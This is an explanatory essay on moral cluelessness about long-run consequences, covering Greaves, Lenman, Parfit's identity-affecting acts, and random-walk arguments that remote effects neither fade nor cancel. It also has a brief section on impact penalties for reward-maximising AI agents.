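# Cluelessness about long-run consequences and the measurement of an AI agent's impact

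## Acts, consequences and expected value

A woman walking home from work stops to help an old lady across the road. The old lady gets across safely, which is plainly good. But stopping also makes both of them a little later for the rest of the day, and they in turn delay or hurry other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds are enough to change which child it is (the next section explains the mechanism step by step). That child will do things over a lifetime that the other possible child would not have done, and may have children too, and so on for as long as there are people. No one can predict these effects, and together they very probably matter more, for better or worse, than one safe crossing. Can anyone still say that stopping to help was good?

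Philosophers call this difficulty cluelessness. The road-crossing example comes from Hilary Greaves's *Cluelessness* (2016), but the worry is much older. G. E. Moore thought in 1903 that no judgment of right and wrong could claim even to be probable unless someone could show that remote effects do not overturn our verdicts. Cowen, in *The Epistemic Problem Does Not Refute Consequentialism* (2006), finds an early statement of the problem in William Whewell, to whom John Stuart Mill replied in 1852. Greaves, Cowen and several others set out to rebut the version James Lenman gave in a 2000 paper.

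### Who has the problem

Lenman argued against consequentialism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* defines it as the view that normative properties, such as the rightness of an act, depend only on consequences. In the classic form, which Jeremy Bentham, Mill and Henry Sidgwick defended, an act is right if no other act open to the person would produce a greater balance of good over bad, counting everybody. An earlier promise to do the act matters only through the effects of breaking it, such as disappointing the person who relied on it.

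This view sets no time limit on consequences, so those in 2300 count as much as those this afternoon. Shelly Kagan, in a passage that Cowen quotes, sums up the resulting objection without endorsing it: an act that all the evidence favoured may later turn out to have had horrible results, and since any event can go on having effects throughout history, nobody will ever be able to say for sure that the act was right.

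Ignorance of long-run consequences is probably a problem for other moral theories as well as consequentialism. J. J. C. Smart, himself a utilitarian, pointed out in 1973 that this ignorance would be fatal to the moral system of W. D. Ross, whose several separate duties include keeping promises and beneficence, the duty to do good to others. Norcross (1990), *Consequentialism and the Unforeseeable Future*, reprints the passage. Someone who follows Ross has to weigh a promise against the good she could do by breaking it, which she can't do if she has no idea how much good that is. Greaves agrees, and cites Smart, Kagan and Elinor Mason as having noticed before her that the problem extends well beyond consequentialism. She argues that any plausible moral theory gives the goodness of consequences some weight, and so needs some way of telling which consequences are better.

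Mason goes further in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004), arguing that the problem also arises outside ethics. She thinks we cannot reason about what to do, even for our own sakes, without treating unforeseeable consequences as though they cancelled out. A man who picks between two jobs purely for his own benefit, for example, does so without knowing which of them will put him on a train that crashes in eleven years.

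Many philosophers have written as if the problem were peculiar to consequentialism, and Greaves counts Lenman, Cowen and Norcross among them. Someone who believes in keeping promises can still keep them when she despairs of comparing consequences, whereas a consequentialist has nothing else to go by. But most people who believe in moral constraints, such as those against lying or killing, may also face the problem. They are moderates, and Chappell (2023), in *The Cluelessness Objection*, notes that moderates allow the constraints to give way when the stakes are high enough. If the unforeseen stakes are as large as the road-crossing story suggests, they are high for nearly every act.

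### Foreseeable effects, credence and expected value

The old lady's safe arrival is a foreseeable effect of helping her. Foreseeable effects, in the ordinary sense, are those we can predict with reasonable confidence. They can be distant or indirect. For example, a government that bans lead in petrol can foresee effects on children decades later.

Greaves widens the definition, and most of the argument depends on the wider version. An effect also counts as foreseeable if we can tell that the act makes it more or less likely, however improbable it remains. For example, a driver who runs a red light on an empty road at three in the morning will almost certainly not hit anyone. But we know that running the light raises the chance of a crash, so the crash is a foreseeable effect and she should take it into account. Setting off at 2.01 instead of 2.00 may also lead to a crash, but there is no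 reason to think a crash more likely at one time than at the other. An effect can therefore be easy to imagine and still be unforeseeable, because we have no overall reason to connect it with one choice rather than the other.

How likely an outcome is gets measured, usually, by credence, which is a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Someone who has no idea how a fair coin will land has a credence of 0.5 in heads. The relevant probability could be either the one a person actually assigns or the one her evidence supports. These can differ, as when a gambler has a credence of 0.9 that his lucky number is due but no evidence for it. Greaves defines her terms by the person's own credences, but she mentions the alternative and says the distinction hardly matters for most of her purposes.

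Credences let us compare acts whose results are uncertain. The expected value of an act is the average of the values of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability. The name is a little misleading, since the expected value may not be a possible outcome. For example, the expected number of heads in a single toss of a fair coin is one half.

Norcross illustrates the calculation with an example. A dictator, whom you have reason to trust, tells you that you may decide whether a prisoner named Smith lives or dies. Refusing to choose counts as choosing death. The fate of a second prisoner, Jones, also depends on a coin that you will never see. If it lands heads, Jones shares Smith's fate, and if it lands tails, he gets the opposite one. If you spare Smith, he lives for certain and Jones has an even chance, so the expected number of lives saved is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. If you condemn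 Smith, it is only 0 + 0.5 = 0.5, so you should obviously spare him.

Norcross adds a third prisoner, Wilson, who has his own coin that works the same way. The two coins can land in four equally likely ways.

| Coins | Lives saved if you spare Smith | Lives saved if you condemn Smith |
|---|---|---|
| Both heads | 3 | 0 |
| Jones heads, Wilson tails | 2 | 1 |
| Jones tails, Wilson heads | 2 | 1 |
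| Both tails | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 2 | 1 |

Sparing Smith still comes out exactly one life ahead on average. With two prisoners, it could never do worse than condemning him, but with three there is one chance in four that it does, as the fourth row shows, and you would never find out. Norcross thinks this should not affect your choice at all, and it is hard to see how anyone could justify condemning Smith because of it.

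### Objectively and subjectively better

The fourth row also shows how two senses of "better" can favor different acts. Of two acts, the objectively better one has the better actual consequences. The subjectively better one has the higher expected value, given the person's credences at the time of choosing. If both coins have landed tails, condemning Smith is objectively better and sparing him is subjectively better. Neither judgment is mistaken, because the first is about how things turn out and the second is about what it makes sense to do beforehand.

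An act can be subjectively better than another even though it will probably turn out objectively worse. Chappell compares a ten per cent chance of saving a million lives with the certainty of saving one. The gamble has an expected value of 100,000 lives and is by far the better choice, but nine times out of ten it will turn out worse. This matters for cluelessness because an argument that we can never tell which act will *probably* turn out better does not by itself show that we can never tell which has the higher expected value.

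Consequentialists have long disagreed about whether an act's actual or expected consequences decide if it is right. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alice buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home, and the bus crashes in a freak accident and kills the runaway. Some consequentialists accept that Alice acted wrongly, though blamelessly, since she could not have known. Others find this absurd and judge her by the consequences she could reasonably have expected. Mason (2015), in *Consequentialism and Moral Responsibility*, puts Bentham, Mill and Smart in the second group. An encyclopedia entry, *Consequentialism* (2020), offers a sensible way to keep both senses, in which we aim for the outcome that is actually best and pursue it by choosing the act with the best expected results.

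Greaves concludes that nobody can ever have a credence much above one half that helping the old lady was objectively better than walking on, or that it was objectively worse. She is far more hopeful about judging whether helping was subjectively better, at least in cases like this one. Fred Feldman has argued the reverse, that expected value leaves us worse off, because we would need to work out the expected value of each act over the whole future of the world before comparing them. Greaves replies that a comparison requires only the difference between the two expected values, which seems right. Anyone can tell that a house is worth more with a garage than without one, even if they don't know what it would sell for either way.

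### The assumption of determinism

A person performs at most one of any two alternative acts, so comparing them by objective betterness always involves at least one future that never happens. The comparison makes sense only if there is a fact about what that future would have been. To guarantee such a fact, Greaves assumes determinism, the thesis that the state of the world at one moment, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that comes after. Given determinism, each act, if described precisely enough, leads to exactly one course of history. She says that dropping the assumption would complicate the discussion without changing anything that matters to it.

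Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, argues that there may be no answer to whether you did the right thing, which is a worse problem than not knowing the answer. Suppose you helped an old lady when you could have gone to the pub, and suppose first that the world contains real chance. If somebody would have tossed a coin after you got to the pub, Hájek says there is no true answer to whether it would have landed heads, since it might have landed either way. Which child is conceived depends on chance in much the same way. Determinism doesn't solve the problem either. "Going to the pub" doesn't specify whether you walk in at 17 or 18 milliseconds past the second, and if a difference that small can determine who comes to exist, the act as described leads to no particular future.

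Greaves's proviso that the description of the act be precise enough avoids the second half of this, but acts described that precisely are not the ones people choose between. People choose between going to a pub and not going, not between entering it at one millisecond and entering it at the next, and a moral theory has to compare acts as coarse as those. Hájek's objection is much weaker against reasoning with probabilities. He imagines a psychopath who wires a doomsday device to a fair coin. It is not true that billions *would* die if the psychopath did this, nor that they would all survive, so a theory that considers only what would happen fails to capture what is wrong with the act. Expected value does capture it, because an even chance of billions of deaths has an extremely bad expected value.

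### The same difficulty in a machine

Designers of AI agents have run into a similar problem while trying to stop their systems from doing accidental damage. An AI agent here is a program that picks its actions to collect as much reward as possible, where the reward is a number its designers use to score how well it does its task. A robot rewarded only for fetching a cup has no reason to walk around a vase in its path. Its designers could take off points for breaking the vase, but they cannot list in advance everything the robot should leave alone. One proposal is therefore to subtract an impact penalty from the reward, which grows with how much the robot changes the world compared with a baseline, usually the world in which it does nothing. But a robot that walks around the vase changes the world too. By crossing the room it delays somebody for a few seconds, and the effects spread as they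 did in the case of the old lady, until almost everything is different from what it would have been. If the penalty counts every change for all time, this robot loses nearly as many points as one that walks through the vase. A later section gives the formula. The two problems differ in that the woman at the roadside wants to know which future is better, while the penalty measures only how different one future is from another, whether or not the difference is an improvement.

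## How ordinary acts change which people are born

### From a short delay to a different child

Suppose that the woman who helps the old lady in Greaves's road-crossing example is twenty seconds late as a result. A driver who would have reached the next crossing just after she had crossed now has to wait for her, and so does the bus behind him. A passenger on the bus gets home later and meets a neighbour on the stairs whom she would otherwise have missed. Each of these people delays or hurries others, and most never notice.

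By the evening the disturbance may have reached a couple who were going to conceive a child that night. They will probably still conceive, but Greaves thinks that a delay of even a few seconds is overwhelmingly likely to change which sperm fertilises the egg. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) argue in *The paralysis argument* that a few milliseconds may be enough, since a typical ejaculation contains about 200 million sperm. They define an identity-affecting action as one that affects which people ever exist, and by that definition the woman has just performed one.

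The new child goes to school, takes a job that someone else would have got, and perhaps causes a car crash. The pause at the roadside caused every difference between this child's life and the life of the child who would otherwise have been born. Greaves expects the act to affect the identities of more people with each generation.

Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, calls such a child Max and argues that it is arbitrary to call the woman's help "the" cause of his existence. Max would not exist if she had walked on, but he also wouldn't exist if any of countless other things had gone differently. That seems right, and it is a good reason not to praise or blame her for what Max does. But we can still compare the two acts, because Max lives in one future and not in the other, even if neither act is the only cause of anything.

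Friederich also notes that helping makes some later events more likely. Five years later, the woman is more likely to have befriended the old lady, or to have fallen in love with the old lady's son, than if she had never stopped. On the wider definition of "foreseeable", these effects are foreseeable, however improbable, while Max is not.

MacAskill and Mogensen estimate that an act has probably changed a conception if it alters 700,000 days, counting each person's day separately and assuming that people produce one child each on average. They give no working, and the threshold looks high. A life of eighty years has about 29,000 days, so on their assumption 29,000 altered days would already include one day of conception on average. The larger figure would make sense if most disturbances to a day of conception left the conception unchanged. They conclude from their estimate that some drives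 to the supermarket probably change nobody's identity. But the effects of a drive continue after that day, and they add that if it slightly alters the whole life of just one other person, it will on average have changed the timing of one conception.

### Why the time of conception matters

The idea that timing determines who is born comes mainly from Derek Parfit. In "The Non-Identity Problem", chapter 16 of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he defends the Time-Dependence Claim, which holds that if your parents had not conceived you when they did, you would never have existed. He mentions a woman who enjoyed wondering who she would have been if her parents had married other people, and he answers that she would have been no one.

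Parfit then weakens the claim. A child conceived a few days before or after you would have grown from the same egg but almost certainly from a different sperm, and so would have had only some of your genes. To avoid having to decide whether that child would have been you, Parfit claims only that you would not exist if you had not been conceived within a month of the actual date. This follows from the Origin View, which holds that a person could only have grown from the pair of cells from which he did grow, because no child conceived outside that month would have come from the same pair. Other philosophers think you could have grown from different cells, but in an earlier essay, *The Further Future*, Parfit says that on their view too, your identity depends partly on when you were conceived.

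But the road-crossing example depends on a difference of seconds, so it falls under the case Parfit left open, where the egg is the same and the sperm is different. On the Origin View, a different sperm makes a different person, because the pair of cells is different. Shiller reaches the same result in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects* with a definition based on parents and DNA. It holds that no two people can share both the same parents and the same DNA, and that nobody could have had different parents or different DNA. Identical twins are an exception to the first half, but they make no difference here. Shiller knows that philosophers disagree about personal identity and offers this only as a working definition.

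Cluelessness probably doesn't depend on who is right about identity. Even if both possible children would have been Max, they would still have had different genes and led different lives. Greaves says she could make the same points without appealing to identity.

Human cells carry their DNA in 23 pairs of chromosomes, and an egg or a sperm receives one chromosome from each pair at random. Each parent can therefore produce more than 8 million (2²³) combinations, according to Macmillan's textbook *The Beginnings of Life*. A couple's children could have any of about 70 trillion (2⁴⁶) combinations, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The surprising variability of brothers and sisters* (2021).

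In the road-crossing case the egg is already there, so only the father's 8 million combinations matter. Among 200 million sperm, each combination would occur about 24 times, and a random change of sperm would give the same child about once in 8 million cases. The real chance is far smaller because the two chromosomes of a pair exchange stretches of DNA before a parent passes one of them on, as The Tech Interactive's *If identical twins get pregnant by the same man will their children* mentions. *Common variation in meiosis genes shapes human recombination and aneuploidy* reports an average of 49.3 exchanges on the mother's side and 32.0 on the father's, based on 46,861 embryos. The exchanges can happen in so many places that the father practically never produces the same sperm twice, and 70 trillion is a huge underestimate.

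### Direct and indirect effects on identity

Shiller calls an act directly identity-affecting if it changes who is born without a long chain of accidents. His examples include murdering a would-be parent, matching two people who go on to have children, and changing which sperm meets which egg. Other acts are indirectly identity-affecting because they lead to direct ones. In one of his examples, someone's choice of cereal changes what a roommate eats for breakfast and then the roommate's plans for dinner, which leads some friends to have sex at a slightly different time and conceive a different child. Helping the old lady is also indirectly identity-affecting.

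MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* draws a similar contrast between "patently" identity-affecting acts and the seemingly insignificant acts that help cause them. The notes add that many of the most morally significant acts are of the patent kind, including killings, abortions and decisions to have a child. A sceptic who doubts that twenty seconds at a roadside ever affect who is conceived would therefore still have to account for the effect of killings on which people are born.

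### How fast the changes spread

Shiller says that changes in a few people in one generation lead on average to changes in at least twice as many in the next, then four times as many, then eight. Suppose that Max and all his descendants each have two children, always with someone from outside the family. Max then has 1,024 descendants in the tenth generation, about a million in the twentieth, and 8.6 billion in the thirty-third, which is more than the number of people alive today. At 25 years a generation, reaching the thirty-third takes 825 years.

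Real families don't stay apart like this. After some centuries, Max's descendants start having children with each other. When both parents descend from him, the doubling counts their two children twice. The same overlap occurs among ancestors. *Zen and deep evolution* calculates that the family tree of a person alive today has about 1.1 trillion places a thousand years back, when some 50 million people lived in Europe. The same people must therefore each fill thousands of places. Lines also die out, and Max may have no children at all.

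Descent alone therefore spreads more slowly than the doubling suggests. According to *Genes and queens*, a simulation places the most recent common ancestor of everyone on Earth about 3,400 years ago. That is 136 generations, four times as many as the simple calculation gives, and most people's descendants would take even longer to include everyone. A person's existence can depend on an ancestor from whom they inherited almost no DNA. *Genes and queens* estimates that someone 33 generations below William the Conqueror carries, on average, less than one letter of his genetic code, out of 3.2 billion, but this person would not have been born without him.

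Indirect effects speed up the spread of changes in who is born, probably by much more than shared ancestry slows it down. Max can change who is born without being anybody's ancestor, by holding up a queue or introducing two friends. Suppose he changes a hundred conceptions in this way, and each of the resulting people does the same. The number of people who would not otherwise have been born then grows a hundredfold per generation and passes 8 billion in the fifth, after about 125 years.

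The hundred is only an illustration, and here too the changes would soon overlap. But Parfit uses a similar period in his example of a community choosing between two economic policies. After one or two centuries, he thinks, nobody living there would have been born if it had chosen the other policy. In support, he asks how many of us could say that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars. A policy affects everyone from the start, so a pause at the roadside would presumably take longer to have this effect.

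### Wronging someone and making the future worse

Parfit was mainly interested in a different puzzle, which he called the non-identity problem. A 14-year-old girl chooses to have a child, although she could give a child a better start in life by waiting several years. As a result, her son has a hard time, but his life is worth living. Most people want to say her decision was bad for her son, but if she had waited, she would have had a different child and he would never have existed, so it is hard to see how it was worse for him. The problem is to explain what is wrong with such choices.

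The problem also arises for whole societies. In a case Parfit calls Depletion, a community uses up its resources. Its quality of life is slightly higher for two centuries, then much lower for many centuries, than it would have been under conservation. The people in those later centuries would never have existed under conservation, and their lives are worth living, so depletion is worse for none of them.

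This problem arises from the thought that whatever is bad must be bad for someone, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* calls the person-affecting intuition. Parfit rejects it. He claims that if the same number of people would live in either outcome, the worse outcome is the one in which people have a lower quality of life, whoever they are. He thinks the objection to Depletion is just as strong as it would be if the same people were going to live either way. He admits that his claim doesn't cover outcomes with different numbers of people, and he calls the wider principle that would cover them Theory X.

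In Depletion, we know which future is worse but find it hard to say whom the choice wrongs, whereas in the road-crossing case we don't know which future is worse. This would trouble us even if we were certain that the woman had wronged nobody, so solving the non-identity problem would leave us just as clueless. Parfit's solution asks us to compare how well people live in the two futures, which we can't do in the road-crossing case. Some theorists mentioned by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy try to dissolve the problem by questioning what it takes to be the same person. If "the girl's first child" were the same person whenever she had him, her decision would be worse for him. But the child born later would still do different things, and we would know just as little about the consequences.

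The two problems are connected in one way, because someone who holds strictly to the person-affecting intuition has much less to be clueless about. Once the two futures have no people in common, neither can be worse for anyone whose life is worth living, so most of the unforeseen effects no longer count in the comparison. But this person also has no objection to Depletion on behalf of the people who suffer from it, which few would want to accept.

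Parfit noticed that ordinary choices have unpredictable effects on who is born and how many people there are. He says we can morally ignore these effects because we cannot predict what they would be. Much of the later literature on cluelessness is about whether he is right.

### Acts that might change nobody

A small delay may change who is born even when the person delayed gets home at the same time. If the woman was going to wait four minutes for a train, helping the old lady only shortens her wait. But she now stands at a different place on the platform and sits next to a different passenger, and if milliseconds matter to which child is conceived, this probably changes a conception before long.

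Better exceptions are situations in which hardly anybody is left to affect. Joe Slater, in a 2026 paper in *The Journal of Ethics*, discusses "closed scenarios", in which an act's effects cannot spread on a massive scale. An example might be the last two people on Earth, both too old to have children, deciding how to share their food. If such cases are possible, consequentialists can make moral judgments about them. Slater doesn't expect many people to find this satisfying, and it doesn't help with the choices people actually face.

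### Whether different people make a different future

A world full of different people might still be about as good as the one it replaced. Shiller says that if the replacements behaved much as the originals would have, a complete change of population would not guarantee any great change in politics, culture or anything else we care about. He therefore treats the move from different people to a very different world as a separate step in the argument. He supports it by pointing to the big personalities of history, since the twentieth century would have been very different without Hitler. The MIT notes suggest a reply, though one we cannot test, that Hitler's birth may not have been necessary for the Holocaust.

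Children of the same parents differ. The Philadelphia Inquirer tells of a couple who couldn't read music but bought a piano because the mother thought that, with eight children, at least one would be musical. The sixth became a keen pianist. The story also supports the other side, because the mother had no idea which child would play but was right that one would. A large population may be just as sure to contain its share of surgeons and murderers, whoever they turn out to be.

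MacAskill and Mogensen report that an average American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, that three in every thousand accidents involve a death, and that about 100 people in the United States die on the roads each day. If every driver were replaced with somebody else, different people would die, though the daily total might stay close to 100. But the total would be very unlikely to stay exactly the same for centuries, and a single extra death outweighs the good of one safe crossing. A difference of about that size is enough to raise the cluelessness worry. Shiller asks about much larger outcomes, such as whether a country becomes a democracy or commits genocide, and argues that chance usually keeps a routine act from making much difference to them.

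## Why unforeseen effects are probably larger than foreseen ones

### Lenman's story and his premises

Different people do different things, but the resulting differences could still be small, or the good and bad could nearly cancel out. James Lenman argued in his 2000 paper that a great many acts have enormous unforeseen effects, and that the foreseeable effects are trivial by comparison.

Lenman illustrates this with a story, which Shiller quotes at length. In southern Germany, around 100 BC, a bandit called Richard raids a village and kills everyone except a pregnant woman called Angie, whom he spares on a whim. Angie is an ancestor of Adolf Hitler, so Lenman counts the millions Hitler killed as victims of Richard's decision to spare her.

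Shiller's discussion suggests that Angie is not a special case, though the story looks unfair because Lenman picked out her worst descendant. About a hundred generations separate her from Hitler, so his family tree has about 2¹⁰⁰ places in her generation. The same people must fill many of those places, and Shiller thinks that most people of Angie's time who had any descendants in the twentieth century were ancestors of Hitler.

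By the same reasoning, Angie was presumably also an ancestor of many of the soldiers who defeated Hitler. And Richard's murders were as necessary for Hitler's birth as his sparing of Angie, since sparing another villager would also have changed who was born afterwards. So the story shows how large a decision's unforeseen effects could be compared with the one life Richard knew he was saving, but it gives us no reason to think that mercy tends to do harm.

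MIT OpenCourseWare's notes on the paper break the argument into numbered steps. The factual part consists of two premises and a conclusion:

1. Acts that affect who is born, and acts that lead to such acts, normally have huge effects that nobody can trace. The notes call this "massive and inscrutable causal ramification".
2. Many of the most morally significant acts plainly affect who is born, and a very large number of seemingly trivial acts help to bring about acts that do.
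3. Therefore many of the most significant acts, and a very large number of trivial ones, have huge and untraceable effects, and their foreseeable effects are "a drop in the ocean".

Lenman goes on to conclude that consequentialism is false, which a later section discusses.

The premise about huge effects also assumes that if different people existed, the world would be different. Cowen rejects Lenman's conclusion but accepts this assumption, and defends it well. He finds Tolstoy's view that the great men of history had no impact implausible in the light of Hitler, Lenin and Mao. He adds that the argument needs only a very small number of people to matter, because some of today's small changes will affect whether those few exist a generation or two from now. If Hitler's great-great-grandfather had stopped to pick one more daisy, many of the effects might have come to nothing, but Cowen thinks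 Europe would still be a very different place today.

Even huge effects don't have to change which act is better, though. Suppose Max is born because the woman helped the old lady, and does a thousand good deeds. If the woman had walked on, another child would have been born and done a thousand equally good deeds. The comparison between the two acts depends only on the difference between their effects, which is zero in this case.

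Anyone who judges acts by their foreseeable effects has to defend what Greaves calls non-reversal, the claim that counting the unforeseen effects would not reverse the verdict we reach from the foreseeable ones. She considers two defences, that remote effects fade and that they cancel out, and thinks both are bad.

### Ripples on a pond

In section 93 of *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore suggested that the effects of an act fade. He argued that the further we get from the moment of choice, the more events depend on other circumstances, which are the same whichever act we choose. An act's effects begin as a prominent change in a small area and become slight changes over a wide one, and most things of great value or disvalue are prominent and local. Moore therefore thought that, after a while, the futures that follow from two alternative acts would probably be almost equally good, and any remaining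 difference would be unlikely to outweigh an obvious difference at the start.

Moore suggested this tentatively, as something that might justify our ordinary judgments. Smart was more confident, and wrote in 1973 that remote consequences "rapidly approximate to zero like the furthermost ripples on a pond", so we don't normally need to consider them.

Ripples fade because the stone gives the water a fixed amount of energy, which spreads over a larger and larger circle and is partly lost to friction. But when a delay of twenty seconds leads to the birth of Max, the effects that follow aren't limited by the energy of the original delay. Max eats, works, marries and drives with his own energy, and so does everyone who exists because of him. The effects of the delay can therefore keep growing, like a fire started by a match dropped in a dry forest.

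Changed births also undermine two of Moore's assumptions. He assumed that the other circumstances would be the same whichever act we chose, but after a few generations they consist largely of people who exist in only one of the two futures. He also assumed that an act has little influence on an event with many other causes. Shiller replies that an event can have many causes and still be highly sensitive to each of them. For example, a telephone call depends on eleven digits, and changing any one of them will connect you to a different person. Conception is sensitive in the same way. Shiller adds that Moore wrote when little was known about genetics and may not have grasped how changes in who is born multiply.

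The later effects need not be slight either. Greaves says that when one child is born instead of another, many or most of the things that only that child would do make more difference than one old lady's safe crossing. This seems right for ordinary lives, since bringing up a child well or crippling someone in a car accident matters more than getting across a road. The number of changed births also grows with each generation, whereas the pond analogy requires the effects to become less important over time.

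Many effects do fade. Cowen's example is a driver whose conduct in traffic makes no difference in the end because of the lights and obstacles further on. But the pond analogy holds only if every effect fades. Suppose the woman's pause creates a thousand small disturbances, each with an independent one-in-a-hundred chance of changing a conception. The chance that none of them does is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000.

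A more modern version of the fading claim is that the people will be different, but an ordinary act won't much change the odds of war, democracy or anything else on that scale. Shiller defends this version on the assumption that the world contains real chance, and the next section covers it.

### Whether remote effects cancel out

Even if remote effects stay large, the good and bad ones may offset each other. Max will do some harm and some good, as will everyone else whose existence depends on the act, and over thousands of years the sum may settle close to zero. Greaves calls this assumption the cancellation postulate. She says that it has to hold with high probability, and more and more precisely as the time horizon lengthens, or the remainder could still outweigh the foreseeable effect.

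According to Greaves, Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, finds cancellation plausible a priori but admits there is no evidence for it. His main argument is that cluelessness should trouble consequentialists no more than scepticism about the external world troubles people who believe in it. This comparison may explain why the lack of evidence doesn't much worry him, since nobody has independent evidence that they aren't dreaming either. But what we know about births and probability suggests that remote effects don't cancel, and we have no similar reason to think that we are dreaming.

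Greaves says that Cowen regards cancellation as an adequate answer to the cluelessness worry, at least for big actions. Cowen's paper doesn't really support this reading. He says that long-run random effects will sometimes offset each other, but that "we cannot count on all or even most perturbations to cancel out". His own answer is that some short-run benefits are large enough to pursue however uncertain the long run is.

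### The random walk

Greaves uses random walks to reply to the cancellation postulate. A walker starts at zero on a number line and repeatedly tosses a fair coin, moving up one step for heads and down one for tails. Each step represents one unforeseen difference between the future in which the woman helps the old lady and the future in which she walks on. A step up favours helping, a step down favours walking on, and each is worth as much as one safe crossing. If the effects cancelled, the walker would almost certainly be near zero after many tosses.

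After four tosses, there are 16 equally likely sequences. Six end at zero, eight end two steps away and two end four steps away. The expected distance from zero is therefore (8 × 2 + 2 × 4) / 16 = 1.5 steps.

For longer walks, it is easier to work with the square of the final position. Expanding it gives the square of each step, which is always 1, plus products of different steps. Each product is equally likely to be −1 or +1, so the products average to zero. After n steps the average square is therefore exactly n, and the typical distance from zero is about √n. The expected distance is slightly smaller, about 0.8√n for large n (the exact factor is √(2/π)).

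After 10,000 steps the expected distance from zero is about 80, and the chance of ending exactly at zero is about 0.8 per cent. At a distance of 80, the steps left over are worth eighty safe crossings, or eighty times the woman's good deed. This is so even though more than 99 per cent of the steps have offset each other, as a defender of cancellation could point out.

The belief that unforeseen effects cancel out probably comes from the fact that the proportion of heads gets closer to one half the more we toss a coin. The proportion is typically about four percentage points away from one half after 100 tosses, and only about 0.4 after 10,000. But the typical difference between the numbers of heads and tails grows from 8 to 80. In slides for a talk on the subject, Greaves says that the average net effect is zero but that its average magnitude is nowhere near zero.

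Even one changed birth makes it hard to believe that the unforeseen effects cancel exactly. The total good done in Max's life would have to match the total good that the other possible child would have done, to within the value of one safe crossing. We wouldn't expect that, just as we wouldn't expect two strangers' lifetime earnings to match to within a penny.

### Why credence stays near one half

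How confident the woman should be that helping was objectively better depends on where the walk ends. The safe crossing gives helping an advantage of one, and the unforeseen effects add or subtract the walk's total. If the walk ends above zero, helping was better even without the safe crossing. If it ends exactly at zero, helping was better because of the safe crossing. If it ends below zero, not helping was better, because after an even number of steps the walk is at least two below and the safe crossing makes up only one. Walks are equally likely to end above or below zero, and the safe crossing decides the matter only in the rare walks that end exactly at zero.

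| Unforeseen differences | Expected distance from zero | Chance of ending exactly at zero | Chance that helping turns out better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 8% | 54% |
| 10,000 | 80 | 0.8% | 50.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 798 | 0.08% | 50.04% |

Greaves accepts the cluelessness worry about objective betterness in this sense. Non-reversal holds in only about half of all cases, so she says we are never justified in having a credence well above one half that one act is objectively better than another. Cowen mentions that the time horizon might be short, for example because an asteroid strikes the earth. But even if there were a 2 per cent chance of everything ending before the remote effects had built up, the chance that helping was better would be only about 51 per cent.

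The figures depend heavily on the coin being fair. If each step favoured helping with a probability of 0.51 instead of 0.5, then after 10,000 steps the walk would end 200 steps above zero on average, and helping would turn out better about 98 per cent of the time. A credence near one half is therefore reasonable only if we have no reason to think that the unforeseen effects favour one of the acts even slightly. We don't seem to have such a reason in the case of the old lady. If we did, the tendency would count as a foreseeable effect on Greaves's wider definition. It is harder to say whether lacking a reason entitles us to treat the coin as fair. Lenman raises this question against the reply that unforeseen effects cancel in expectation.

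### Steps of different sizes

Greaves calls the assumption of equal steps a simplification. When sizes vary, the average square of the final position is the sum of the average squares of the individual steps, so the biggest steps contribute the most. If one of the 10,000 steps is worth 1,000 crossings, the walk will almost always end roughly 1,000 steps from zero, because the other 9,999 mostly cancel out. So if Cowen is right that a few people matter far more to history than everybody else, a walk with equal steps underestimates how much the two futures will differ.

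Unequal steps can prevent a reversal only if they shrink over time. If the first step is half of what it would take to reverse the verdict, the second a quarter, the third an eighth and so on, the total never becomes large enough to reverse it. But shrinking steps are just effects that fade, as in the pond analogy, so the random walk refutes cancellation only for someone who has already rejected that analogy.

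The typical effect would also have to shrink quickly. The square of each generation's contribution is proportional to the number of people affected times the square of the typical effect, so if the number of people doubles each generation, the typical effect has to shrink by more than 29 per cent per generation for the contribution to fall. There seems to be no reason to expect this, since a person born in 2300 can presumably do about as much good or harm as a person born today.

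### Steps that depend on each other

Steps are independent if knowing how one went doesn't help you predict the others. This is plainly false of the things a single person does, since generous people tend to be generous repeatedly, and Greaves says she is only pretending it is true for the sake of argument. Suppose that Max is a decent man who does 10,000 things that matter and has a 60 per cent chance of doing good each time. His total will be about 2,000 steps above zero, 25 times the expected distance for an independent walk of the same length. The unforeseen effects are therefore even larger when steps tend to go the same way.

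For the cancellation postulate to hold, later steps must instead tend to undo earlier ones. Some do. If Max becomes a surgeon and the other possible child would not have, most of his patients would still have had their operations without him, because the hospital would have hired somebody else. But a mechanism like this would have to be almost perfect for the effects to cancel. If it exactly undid 99 per cent of the 10,000 differences and left the other 100 independent, the expected distance from zero would still be about 8.

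A country can also recover from an effect without undoing it. If it fights a war because of something Max did, it may be back to normal fifty years later, with its cities rebuilt and its population as large as it would have been, but the people who died in the war still lost the rest of their lives. Ordinary recovery only brings the country back to normal. For the effects to cancel, the country would have to become better off than it would have been without the war, by just enough to make up for the harm.

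### When the foreseeable effect is very large

Greaves's conclusion covers every pair of acts, which the random walk alone doesn't quite establish. Cowen asks us to imagine stopping a suicide bomber from detonating a nuclear device in midtown Manhattan, which would save millions of lives. Suppose the figure is three million, and that stopping him also changes the identity of everyone born over the next 10,000 years. At 8 billion people per generation and 25 years to a generation, that is 3.2 trillion people. If each of them makes an independent difference of one life saved or lost, the net effect of those differences is typically about √3,200,000,000,000, or 1.8 million lives, away from zero. The three million lives saved at the start exceed this, so stopping the bomber turns out better about 95 per cent of the time.

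If the steps were independent and each worth one life, we could be fairly confident that stopping the bomber does more good than harm, but almost exactly 50 per cent confident that saving one person from drowning does. Our confidence about the bomber would fall with time, to about 57 per cent after a million years.

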